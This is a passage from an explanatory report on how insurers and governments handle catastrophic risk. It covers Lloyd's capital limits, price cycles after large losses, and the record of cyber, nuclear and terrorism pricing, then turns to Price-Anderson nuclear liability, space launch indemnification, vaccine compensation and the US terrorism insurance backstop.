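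Swiss regulators use the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which would count the lone 0.4% policy as a $4 billion loss. This average depends on the size of the worst losses, so somebody has to estimate that size, and for a new technology the estimate may be little better than a guess.

### How insurers cap what they can lose

Besides using models, insurers limit their exposure directly. One limit is the maximum line, which is the most that one insurer will put on a single risk. Intelligent Insurer reported that revised Lloyd's guidelines let syndicates take lines of up to 25% of their gross premiums, with a ceiling of £200 million, before they needed special permission. Under that rule, a syndicate with £400 million of premiums could put £100 million on one satellite, and a syndicate with £2 billion would be limited to £200 million.

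A maximum line does not protect an insurer when thousands of small policies produce claims from the same cause. Insurers limit that exposure by capping the total they will pay for one event or one kind of loss, such as losses from shared software in Gen Re's example. To set a cap well, an insurer has to know which of its customers depend on the same supplier, and the customers may not know this themselves.

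Lloyd's also has syndicates estimate what they would lose in a set of specified disasters, which it calls Realistic Disaster Scenarios. The loss in any scenario should be no more than 80% of the syndicate's capital plus expected profit before reinsurance, and no more than 30% after it. If capital plus expected profit comes to £500 million, the limits are £400 million and £150 million. A syndicate at both limits is relying on reinsurers for £250 million, and the London spiral showed that such reliance can fail badly. Scenarios are useful for a new technology because nobody has to know how likely they are, although somebody has to think of them first.

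An insurer's cheapest protection is to exclude the danger from the policy. An exclusion removes the whole loss from *V* and leaves it with the customer, if the courts read the wording as the insurer does.

### Why prices jump after a large loss

A big loss makes insurance scarcer even if everyone's view of the risk stays the same. If three customers claim from the earlier insurer with 100 independent policies and $40 billion, it has $10 billion left. Three or more will claim in about one year out of thirteen. With $10 billion, the insurer can survive only one more loss, so the 1-in-200 standard lets it sell only ten policies. At an 8% return, these would cost about $167 million each.

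Ninety customers are now without cover, and some of them will bid for it. If 34 customers each paid $294 million, their premiums would bring the insurer's funds back up to $20 billion, enough to survive two losses, as the standard requires for 34 policies. The price would be 2.4 times what it was a year earlier, for the same risk.

New investors could fill the gap, but they may want a higher return, partly because they can't see how many claims are still to come on the old policies. Scarce capital therefore raises premiums most for risks that insurers can't spread. If *r* rises from 8% to 15%, the premium for a policy in a full pool of 100 goes up by 14%, to $139 million, while the premium for the lone policy goes up by two-thirds, to $1.39 billion.

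Another possible explanation for the jump is that insurers learn from a disaster that the risk was greater than they thought. The economists Kenneth Froot and Paul O'Connell compared the two explanations in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (1999), using records from a large reinsurance broker, and concluded that difficulties in raising capital mattered more than revised estimates of the risk. In a 2001 paper, Froot pointed to the market power of reinsurers as a further cause. He also found that most insurers bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest disasters, although in theory this reinsurance should be worth the most to them.

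High prices eventually attract new capital, prices fall, and the cycle starts again. At Lloyd's, prices fell by 6.7% in the first half of 2026, after a 3.5% fall in the same period of 2025, while the volume of business grew by 15.8%. The market still made an underwriting profit of £1.9 billion, but the half-year was fairly quiet for catastrophes. Excluding major claims, claims and expenses rose from 82.1% of premiums to 84.0%. Falling prices make this a good time for a company with an unusual risk to look for cover. But most policies last only a year, so its cover may double in price or become unavailable at the first renewal after a disaster elsewhere.

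### How well insurers have priced new catastrophes

An insurer can have enough capital to pay claims and still misjudge the risk. Trout reviewed how insurers had priced four kinds of catastrophe and concluded that they do reasonably well with dangers they recognise, even when the odds are uncertain, but fail with dangers they have not considered. The main measure of pricing is the loss ratio, claims divided by premiums, which insurers usually aim to keep between 40% and 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that prices were too low or claims unusually heavy, and one below 40% that prices were too high.

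Most of the figures come from cyber insurance. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world and cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. The industry's cyber loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in earlier years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only about the worst 5% had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. Even the worst-hit insurers rarely had ratios much above 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. According to early reports, premiums again did not rise much.

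These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A loss ratio of 32.4% is low enough to count as overpricing on Trout's own scale. It also leaves out much of the loss from the NotPetya cyberattack. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies, which did not clearly include or exclude cyberattacks. Insurers call this silent cover, and claims on it don't count towards the loss ratio for cyber policies.

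The cyber market also has not yet faced a catastrophe of this kind. Trout cites an estimate that a 1-in-250-year cyber loss would cost American insurers alone $30 billion, ten times the worldwide cost of NotPetya. An insurer that charged nothing to cover a 1-in-100-year disaster would still have a 90% chance of getting through a decade with a healthy loss ratio.

Cyber loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised premiums. Trout attributes the rise in losses to the pandemic, which sent people home to work on poorly protected computers, and so counts it as a failure to foresee pandemics and their effects. That may be right, since ratios and premiums later returned to earlier levels. But a surge in cyberattacks is what a cyber policy covers. If any bad year can be blamed afterwards on an unforeseen cause, the claim that insurers price recognised risks well becomes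 hard to disprove.

Insurers' record on nuclear risk is more impressive. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were in effect assuming one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The leading government-commissioned study had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But premiums have to cover the cost of capital as well as expected losses, so an insurer that fully believed the government's figure would still have charged far more than the losses it expected. Unless the calculation strips out the cost of capital, it overstates how dangerous insurers thought reactors were.

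Terrorism is Trout's clearest case of failure. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused $32.5 billion of insured losses, and as insurers pulled back, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. American insurers had reacted little to earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They knew about the danger but had not thought hard about how large it could be.

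Insurers have also mispriced risks they recognised. Satellite insurers have always known that rockets can explode, yet in 2023 their claims came to about 180% of premiums. The reinsurers in the London spiral knew about storms and oil-rig fires but mispriced those risks too.

The pandemic suggests a narrower version of Trout's claim. Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years, partly because capital rules required it, and they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income also knew pandemics could happen, but they had not assigned anyone to estimate what one would cost them, and they took heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some believed they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

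## Nuclear power: insurance pools, shared assessments and capped liability

Insurers recognised the danger of a reactor accident before any private company had built a power reactor. But they could not estimate how likely an accident was, and the worst estimates of the damage far exceeded what they could pay. In the United States, a compromise from 1957 still shapes who pays. Private insurers cover the first part of the damage, and the law limits the nuclear industry's total liability. The government originally covered the damage between the insurers' share and that limit, but reactor owners now cover most of it.

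### The impasse of the 1950s

Until 1954 the federal government owned America's nuclear facilities and bore the risk of accidents. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and run reactors but did not protect them from liability. Francis McCune, who managed General Electric's atomic products division, warned Congress that the damage from an accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, recounts that Congressman Chet Holifield then wondered why companies that had campaigned for private nuclear power were suddenly "a little coy" about building it.

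The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, gave ten insurance executives security clearances so they could study its records. They reported in June 1955 that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything then known in industry. Philip Sporn, the president of an electricity company, pointed out that only experience with reactors would show how likely a catastrophe was, but the industry could not run reactors without insurance. In March 1956 the New York utility Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem, and other utilities said they would not even start building.

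### How insurers raised $60 million

Utilities wanted $50 million to $100 million of liability cover. Butler, in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an insurer's account from 1959, guessed that the whole world market could previously have supplied no more than $20 million for any one risk. Insurers therefore formed pools. One pool wrote to every American shareholder-owned company that sold general liability insurance and asked those that joined to commit at least $25,000 each per reactor. By 1959 it had 141 members and offered $46.5 million. A second pool, of 105 mutual insurers, offered $13.5 million, bringing the total to $60 million. Reinsurers supplied about 30% of this.

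Members had to put all their reactor business through the pools. Earlier American pools had let members choose which risks to hand over. Members handed over the ones they did not want to carry themselves, and those pools lost money. The new rule prevented this adverse selection.

Members also excluded reactor accidents from their ordinary liability policies. Without the exclusion, an insurer that had committed $300,000 through a pool might also have faced claims from the same accident under policies it had sold to the reactor's suppliers. Reinsurers adopted the same exclusion, so unlike the reinsurers in the London spiral, they knew the most they could lose at any one site. American property and liability policies still exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a reactor has to claim against the nuclear industry's cover rather than its own home insurance.

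### What the 1957 Act added

In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published a study of what might happen if a large reactor melted down. It estimated between zero and 3,400 deaths, between zero and 43,000 injuries, and between about $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage. Some experts refused to estimate how likely such an accident was, and others suggested a chance of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year.

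Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. It required owners of large reactors to carry all the private insurance they could get on reasonable terms, which was $60 million. The government promised to pay up to $500 million above that, and the Act capped the total liability of all parties at the combined $560 million. That would have covered 8% of the worst property damage from a meltdown estimated in the AEC's study.

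James Ramey, the staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, suggested the $500 million figure without any calculation of risk, because it was halfway between zero and a billion. AEC staff had wanted an unlimited promise, arguing that any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive who sponsored the bill, doubted that Congress would approve an unlimited commitment.

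### How reactor owners replaced the federal layer

Congress hoped that the industry would eventually manage without federal money. The liability limit stayed at $560 million, so the government's share shrank whenever the insurance pools increased theirs. By 1975, the government's share was down to $435 million. In December of that year, Congress added a layer of coverage paid for by retrospective premiums, which reactor owners owe only after an accident. This layer eventually replaced the government's share for large reactors, and the liability limit now rises with inflation and with the number of reactors in the scheme.

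*Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the layers of insurance as of 2025. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, now sells the first $500 million of cover for each site. The cost of damage above that is split equally among 95 reactors, wherever the accident happens.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount | Running total |
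|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance pool | One policy for the site | $0.50bn | $0.50bn |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.0m | $15.01bn | $15.51bn |
| 5% surcharge, if needed | 95 × $7.9m | $0.75bn | $16.26bn |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount | |

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The pool pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each reactor. A company with ten reactors owes $1 billion even if none of them was involved. Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so collecting the $9.5 billion would take just over four years. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six.

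The advantage of this layer is that nobody has to set the money aside beforehand. Keeping $15 billion ready would cost about $13 million per reactor every year if investors wanted an 8% return. In 2019 owners paid $30,000 per reactor, which covered administration and the pool's promise to advance up to $30 million after an accident if some owners failed to pay.

That promise would cover little, since $30 million is less than two reactors' payments for a single year. The NRC commissioned *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) to advise Congress on renewing the law, and one of its subjects was how much owners could afford. A draft of the report by the NRC estimated that owners could pay at most $20 million to $50 million per reactor a year, based on their 2019 accounts. But a serious accident might also close reactors elsewhere, as happened in Japan after 2011,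 and the owners would then have to pay just as their income fell.

The owner of the damaged reactor also pays for only a small part of the harm to the public. In the $10 billion example, a company whose only reactor melted down would pay $100 million, or 1%, the same as every other reactor's share. Its main financial reason to avoid an accident is therefore the loss of the reactor and the cost of cleaning up the site. The NRC requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance, which they buy from a mutual.

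The 1957 arrangement still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts, which do not contribute to the shared layer. For example, NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. One private policy of up to $74 million would cover the whole plant, and the federal government would pay for damage above that, up to the original limit of $560 million. The Congressional Research Service noted that the NRC has been studying ways to provide more cover for such reactors.

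### Who is liable

The international treaties on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator strictly and exclusively liable. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, the victims can claim compensation from the operator without proving that anyone was careless, but they cannot sue the company that made the valve.

American law achieves most of the same result differently, according to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023). State law still decides who is liable, so victims can sue the valve maker, but the money comes from the operator's insurance and the shared layer, which cover anyone found responsible. Butler's example was the owner of an aeroplane that crashes into a reactor. After a severe release of radiation, the operator and its insurers must also give up most of their legal defences, including that they were not at fault. This makes liability strict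 for the worst accidents but not necessarily for small ones.

Holding only one party liable makes better use of insurers' limited capacity. Suppose a reactor's operator and five suppliers each bought $500 million of liability cover. A single accident could then cost insurers $3 billion, so they would offer each company much less. With one policy covering everyone, the pool can commit its full $500 million to the site. But suppliers then pay for none of the harm to the public, so liability gives them less reason to make safe parts. The operator can partly compensate by inspecting parts and requiring guarantees in its contracts.

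The American approach also leaves more room for dispute. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company that met federal radiation limits can still be liable under a state's ordinary negligence law. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to resolve the disagreement, so a company's liability depends partly on where it operates, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026).

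Lenders have also worried about their exposure. In March 2026, Japan agreed to help pay for a $40 billion programme of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times story reposted by nuclear-news, reports that the talks then ran into difficulty over whether Japanese lenders might be liable for a meltdown. American officials had said the lenders would not be liable, but had not put that promise in legal form. Exclusive liability would have settled the question in advance, because victims could have claimed only from the operator.

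### What the premium reveals about the odds

When the pools first set prices, they had almost no information to base them on. Butler called the process "flying by the seat of your pants". Underwriters looked at how insurers priced large suspension bridges and ocean liners, which are also worth a great deal and rarely lost, but learned little from them. They also asked what banks charged for standby loans, where the bank promises to lend money if the customer needs it. Banks charged 0.25% to 0.5% a year, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million.

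The pools eventually quoted between $30,500 and $364,000 a year for $60 million of cover at a nuclear facility. The highest quote was for a large power reactor. For that reactor, the first $1 million of cover cost $56,000, and the next $4 million cost $28,000 per million. The remaining $55 million cost an average of about $3,600 per million, because the underwriters expected few losses to exceed $5 million.

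Underwriters still set premiums mainly by judgment. They compare reactors by type, use, size, location, containment and operating record, and usually charge most for large reactors near many people and expensive property. They also consider the results of the pool's inspections. A second reactor at the same site costs less to insure because the two share one coverage limit. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.

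That is 0.22% of the $500 million limit. If the premium covered only expected losses and every claim used up the full limit, it would imply one claim every 455 years at each site. In practice, the premium also has to pay for inspections, commissions, lawyers and the insurers' profit, which implies rarer claims. Banks in the 1950s charged at least 0.25% just to keep a loan available, so 0.22% would not be a strange price even for cover that almost never paid out. But not every claim would reach the limit, and the same premium could cover smaller claims more often. If a typical claim cost $70 million, $1.1 million a year would cover one every 64 years.

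The premium also contains no information about the largest accidents. The pool would lose $500 million whether the damage came to $600 million or $600 billion, so its insurers have no reason to estimate which is more likely. The 1981 study that inferred the odds of an accident from premiums therefore could not have shown how bad the accident would be.

Owners also get much of their premium back. Under the Industry Credit Rating Plan, the pool puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve that it can use only for claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years it refunds part of the money, depending on the whole industry's claims record. In 2018 it returned just over $53 million, about 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. At that rate, a site that pays $1.1 million would get back about $760,000. The pool would keep about $340,000, or 0.07% of the limit, plus whatever the reserve had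 earned.

The refund is not guaranteed, and owners got back only 21.5% of the reserve premiums they paid in 1989. The plan began partly because income tax would otherwise have taken much of the money the pools wanted to save for a catastrophe. It also helps correct pricing errors, since owners recover part of the excess a decade later if underwriters set premiums too high, and the reserve helps pay claims if they turn out to be heavy.

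This system has been unusually stable. The pool raised its limit after the Three Mile Island accident and again after September 11, 2001, although several members left because of the terrorism risk. But the limit has not kept up with inflation. It was $450 million in 2019, while the original $60 million was worth more than $500 million in that year's dollars. Six decades of experience persuaded insurers to keep offering cover but not to offer more in real terms, and the growth in the total fund has come from reactor owners.

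### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, and the NRC found no detectable health effects. The pools had $140 million available. After the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave, the pools opened a claims office within 24 hours. They advanced money for food and lodging, paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses.

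The last lawsuit ended in 2003. By then the pools had paid about $71 million for the accident, $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million. No American accident has led to claims large enough to draw on the layer of coverage that reactor owners share, so nobody knows how well it would work.

Three Mile Island was unusual because more of the money went to claimants than to legal and other expenses. From 1957 to 2018, the pools paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents, and roughly 70% of that was expenses. Ten class actions accounted for most of it. Total payments were only about a fifth of the premiums that owners paid.

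In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law did not cap what the operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), owed victims, but by the NRC's count, Japan's rules secured only about $1.1 billion of private money for an accident. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The NRC draft gives a total of over $200 billion, including decontamination, replacement electricity and lost reputation.

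TEPCO could not pay such sums. The government set up a new institution to fund the compensation and backed it with bonds worth 5 trillion yen, about $60 billion at the time. Japan's other nuclear power companies had to contribute, so they shared the cost of another company's accident much as American owners would, but under rules written after the accident. Because TEPCO's liability was unlimited, victims could claim everything they had lost, but most of the money had to come from outside the company.

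The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three reactors on one American site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because the retrospective premiums would apply three times. The yearly cap also applies to each incident, so owners could owe about $74 million per reactor each year. The NRC draft warned that some companies would get into difficulty if they owed more than $50 million. Even so, America's fund in 2020 was larger than the next ten countries' private funds combined. France, with 56 reactors, had less than $1 billion.

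### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call the liability limit a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause. Supporters answer that the Act gives victims a large and certain fund that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

Both can be right, depending on how much the owner is worth. Suppose an accident costs $50 billion. If the owner has $5 billion in assets and only the $500 million policy, victims could recover at most $5.5 billion under ordinary law, compared with $16.3 billion under the Act. If the owner has $30 billion, victims could recover up to $30.5 billion under ordinary law, so the Act protects the owner at their expense. In both cases Congress may decide to pay the rest, but the Act does not specify a source for the money. If Congress paid nothing, the subsidy would come from the victims rather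 than from taxpayers.

Economists have tried to estimate the value of the liability cap. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used insurance premiums to estimate how likely losses of different sizes were, and valued the cap at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and lowered the estimate to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. Estimating the cap's value from premiums requires extrapolating from insured losses to larger, uninsured ones, and the result depends heavily on the method of extrapolation.

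A rough calculation from engineering studies shows how much the result can vary. The NRC draft put the chance of damage to a reactor core at 5% over ten years. If this refers to all American reactors together, the chance is about one in 19,000 per reactor each year. The draft also collected estimates of the worst accident at various plants, the highest of which was $56.8 billion, $40.5 billion more than the fund. The expected cost of that excess depends on what share of meltdowns are that severe. The second column of figures uses $200 billion instead, although American law might not require compensation for everything in the Fukushima total.

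| Meltdowns that reach the worst cost | Worst cost $56.8bn | Worst cost $200bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.2m per reactor a year | $1.0m per reactor a year |
| 1 in 2 | $1.1m per reactor a year | $4.8m per reactor a year |

These are expected losses, and a private insurer would charge far more because it would have to hold the missing $40.5 billion in reserve. If investors required an 8% return on that money, the reserve would cost about $3.2 billion a year, or $34 million for each of the 95 reactors, even if only one meltdown in ten were bad enough to use all of it. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time, that is about $4 per megawatt-hour, compared with about 3 cents for the expected loss alone.

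The gap may help explain why the industry has fought so hard for a protection that the Congressional Budget Office valued so low. Reactor makers and suppliers told the NRC that they would probably leave the business without some limit on liability. They have an interest in saying so, but their answer is consistent with what utilities did in 1956, before there was a law to defend. A risk with a small expected cost can still deter a company if an actual loss would ruin it and nobody will insure the risk at a price close to that expected cost.

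The cap's value also depends on how dangerous the reactor is, so a new design much safer than today's would gain less from it. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending the Act for only ten years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were starting to deploy advanced reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065.

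## When governments take the top of the risk

American reactor owners have taken over most of the layer that the federal government covered in 1957, but governments still cover the largest losses from several other risks. Unlike an insurer, a government can promise to pay $50 billion after a rare disaster without first raising that sum from investors, because it can borrow if the disaster happens. Under such a promise, called a government backstop, taxpayers bear the risk even in years when they pay nothing.

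The United States has used backstops for space launches, vaccines and terrorism, and Britain has a different one for terrorism.

| Scheme | Who pays first | What brings in state money | What the state charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| US space launches | The launch company's insurers | Claims above a calculated loss | Nothing |
| US childhood vaccines | A federal fund | An injury linked to a vaccine | 75 cents per disease on each dose |
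| US emergency vaccines and drugs | The patient's other insurance and benefits | A serious injury linked to the product | Nothing |
| US terrorism | Insurers | A certified attack with insured losses above $200m | Nothing beforehand, surcharges afterwards |
| British terrorism | Insurers, then their shared pool | The pool runs out of money | Part of the pool's premiums |

### Space launches

Satellite insurance pays for a lost satellite, but a rocket that strays off course could also kill people on the ground. SWK's *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* describes how American law has divided this liability into three tiers since 1988. The launch company first buys insurance up to a "maximum probable loss" that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates. The government may then pay further claims up to $1.5 billion in 1988 money, or roughly $4 billion today. The company owes anything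 above that. If the FAA set the maximum probable loss at $200 million and an accident caused $700 million of harm, insurers would pay $200 million and the government could pay the remaining $500 million.

The company never has to buy more than $500 million of cover for harm to outsiders and $100 million for government property. According to PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, a guide to the statute, it can buy less if the world market does not offer that much at a reasonable cost. The companies involved in a launch must agree to bear their own losses instead of suing one another. The government pays only if Congress provides the money and officials have had the chance to help fight the claims and have approved any settlement the government is to fund.

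The regulations in the eCFR define the maximum probable loss as the largest loss that is "reasonably expected". A loss meets this standard if its probability is at least one in ten million for harm to outsiders, or one in 100,000 for government property. Analysts model how a rocket could fail, where the debris would land and how many people it would hit. They then find the number of casualties at the one-in-ten-million threshold and convert it into a sum of money.

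The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised that last step in 2012. The FAA was still valuing each casualty at $3 million, as it had since 1988, and adding a flat 50% for property damage without looking at what was on the ground. For 40 casualties, this method gives $120 million plus $60 million, or $180 million. Raising the $3 million in line with inflation, to about $8.4 million, would give roughly $500 million, the most the law allows. Using the outdated value therefore shifts hundreds of millions of dollars of risk from insurers to taxpayers.

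Launch companies worry about the opposite, that cautious modelling makes them buy insurance they do not need. Congress told the FAA to review its method with both concerns in mind, but GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the review did not fully meet Congress's requirements.

If the calculation is right, the government's promise is worth almost nothing, because a one-in-ten-million chance of paying at most $4 billion has an expected cost of at most $400 per launch. Even at a chance of one in 100,000, the expected cost would be at most $40,000, a small part of the price of a launch. The promise is worth more for large rockets whose calculated loss would exceed the $500 million ceiling, and for any launch whose risk the model understates.

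Launch companies have mostly defended the scheme by pointing to foreign competition. Satellite Today's *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004) reported the argument that American companies needed the government to share the risk because their rivals had state support. *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) notes that some foreign competitors have unlimited government cover. France, for instance, guarantees claims above about €60 million.

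Congress has never made the American scheme permanent. Resources for the Future's *Space Launch Risk Redux* recounts that Congress had extended the scheme four times by 2004 and later renewed it for a year or two at a time. The latest extension, passed as part of a defence bill, runs through September 2028, according to SpaceNews. No launch accident is known to have caused claims large enough to reach the government's tier, so nobody knows how quickly Congress would pay.

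### Vaccines

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and President Gerald Ford soon proposed vaccinating the whole country. The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the programme. They had some experience with the side effects of flu vaccines, but they could not predict how many of 200 million people would sue over an illness that happened to follow the injection. Even baseless lawsuits cost money to defend. The manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without protection, so in August Congress made the federal government the defendant for all claims. The government paid from the first dollar and charged the manufacturers nothing for the protection, but it could recover money from any that had been negligent.

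Clinics vaccinated about 45 million people before officials halted the programme in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The feared epidemic never came. The government eventually paid about $90 million in compensation, or $2 per person vaccinated. Insurers at the time were offering $125 million of liability cover for a single nuclear site, so they could have paid this bill. But they had to decide in advance whether to offer cover, and at the same rate of claims, compensation would have exceeded $400 million if the whole country had been vaccinated.

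A few years later, parents sued over a routine childhood vaccine, the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), there were nine lawsuits from 1978 to 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market, and the third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

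Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund, which began operating two years later. A tax on vaccines finances the fund, at 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a charge of $2.25. An injured person can claim without proving that anyone was at fault. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time of vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Claimants can refuse the award and sue the manufacturer, but *Bruesewitz* bars them from arguing that the company should have designed a safer vaccine.

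The fund has paid out more than $5 billion, and the tax has brought in more than the fund has spent. The fund had a large advantage over the insurers of 1976. Doctors give these vaccines to millions of children every year, so injuries are rare but regular enough to count. Congress can also raise the tax if it turns out to be too low.

A vaccine for a new epidemic has no such record. Under a 2005 law, the health secretary can declare an emergency and give the makers of vaccines, drugs and devices against it immunity from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct. A separate federal programme compensates people with serious injuries, but it pays only what their health insurance and other benefits do not cover. Congress funds it directly rather than through a charge per dose. By mid-2024 the programme had received more than 13,000 claims, nearly all about COVID-19, and had found fewer than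 100 eligible for compensation. The law worked well at getting companies to supply products quickly, but it has done far less for people who say those products injured them.

Sellers of anti-terrorism equipment, such as baggage scanners, can get similar protection under the SAFETY Act of 2002. The Department of Homeland Security decides how much insurance each seller must carry, and that amount caps the seller's liability for a terrorist attack. For some products, the seller can avoid liability entirely. The Act provides no public money for victims, so they bear any losses beyond the seller's liability.

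### After September 11

Insurers that had covered terrorism at no extra charge began to withdraw that cover within days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Airlines were affected first. On September 17, their insurers gave a week's notice that they would cancel cover for harm that war or terrorism caused to people on the ground. They then offered to restore $50 million of this cover, far less than the lenders and leasing companies that financed the aircraft required.

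The US government grounded flights after the September 11 attacks for security reasons, and it had reopened the airspace by September 13. Trout and colleagues mistakenly attribute the grounding to the collapse of terrorism insurance. Losing insurance could have grounded airlines a second time, but governments stepped in before insurers' cancellation notice ran out. The United States took over its airlines' third-party liability above $100 million per attack, and the FAA sold them insurance against war and terrorism until 2014.

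Property owners had to wait longer. Reinsurers excluded terrorism from most of the contracts they renewed in January 2002, and most states let insurers exclude it too. Banks would not lend against large buildings without terrorism cover. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* cites the group's own survey, which found that more than $15 billion of property deals stalled or collapsed over the following 14 months. It also cites a White House estimate of 300,000 lost jobs. The Roundtable lobbies for property owners, and the country was coming out of a recession, so the lack of insurance may explain only part of those losses.

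In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. It requires insurers to offer their commercial customers terrorism cover, which customers can decline, and commits the government to paying part of the claims after a large attack. The Treasury secretary must first certify the attack as terrorism, and can do so only if insured losses exceed $5 million. Federal money becomes available once losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the Act covers. The government pays 80% of losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.

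Suppose an attack on a city centre causes $12 billion of insured losses, all at three insurers.

| Insurer | Last year's premiums | Loss | Deductible | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10bn | $6bn | $2bn | $2.8bn | $3.2bn |
| B | $5bn | $5bn | $1bn | $1.8bn | $3.2bn |
| C | $10bn | $1bn | $2bn | $1.0bn | Nothing |
| Total | $25bn | $12bn | | $5.6bn | $6.4bn |

Insurer A, for example, pays its $2 billion deductible and a fifth of the remaining $4 billion. Insurer C's loss is below its deductible, so it gets no help.

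The government then has to recover its $6.4 billion, plus 40%, through a surcharge on commercial insurance bills across the country, a process called recoupment. The surcharge would raise about $9 billion, or 3.6% of one year's premiums if the affected kinds of insurance bring in $250 billion a year. The surcharge works like the retrospective premiums that reactor owners owe after an accident, except that the insurers' customers pay it.

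The amount the government must recover is capped at the industry's average total deductibles over the past three years, roughly $50 billion, minus what insurers themselves paid. Suppose a much larger attack costs $100 billion, and the affected insurers' deductibles come to $25 billion. Those insurers pay $40 billion and the government pays $60 billion. The government has to recover only $10 billion, which the 40% addition raises to $14 billion. Taxpayers bear the other $46 billion unless the Treasury chooses to collect more. For losses above $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have paid their deductibles owe anything, and Congress would have to decide what to do.

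No attack has ever triggered the programme (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), and the process for certifying an attack is largely untested. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the Treasury never announced whether the attack counted as terrorism under the Act, which left local businesses unsure which of their policies would pay. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026 would require the Treasury to give public notice within 30 days of starting a review, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). It is harder to decide whether a cyberattack counts, and Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes a continuing debate over how the programme should respond to cyberattacks.

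The programme is due to expire on December 31, 2027. The House bill would extend it to the end of 2034, as would a bill the Senate passed in September 2026. But the bills differ, partly because the House version would raise the threshold for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. In the autumn of 2026 the chambers had not yet agreed on one text, so the extension was not law. Few members of Congress want to shrink the government's share. A House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have raised the $200 million trigger to $250 million, lowered the federal share to 70% and ordered a study of charging insurers an annual fee.

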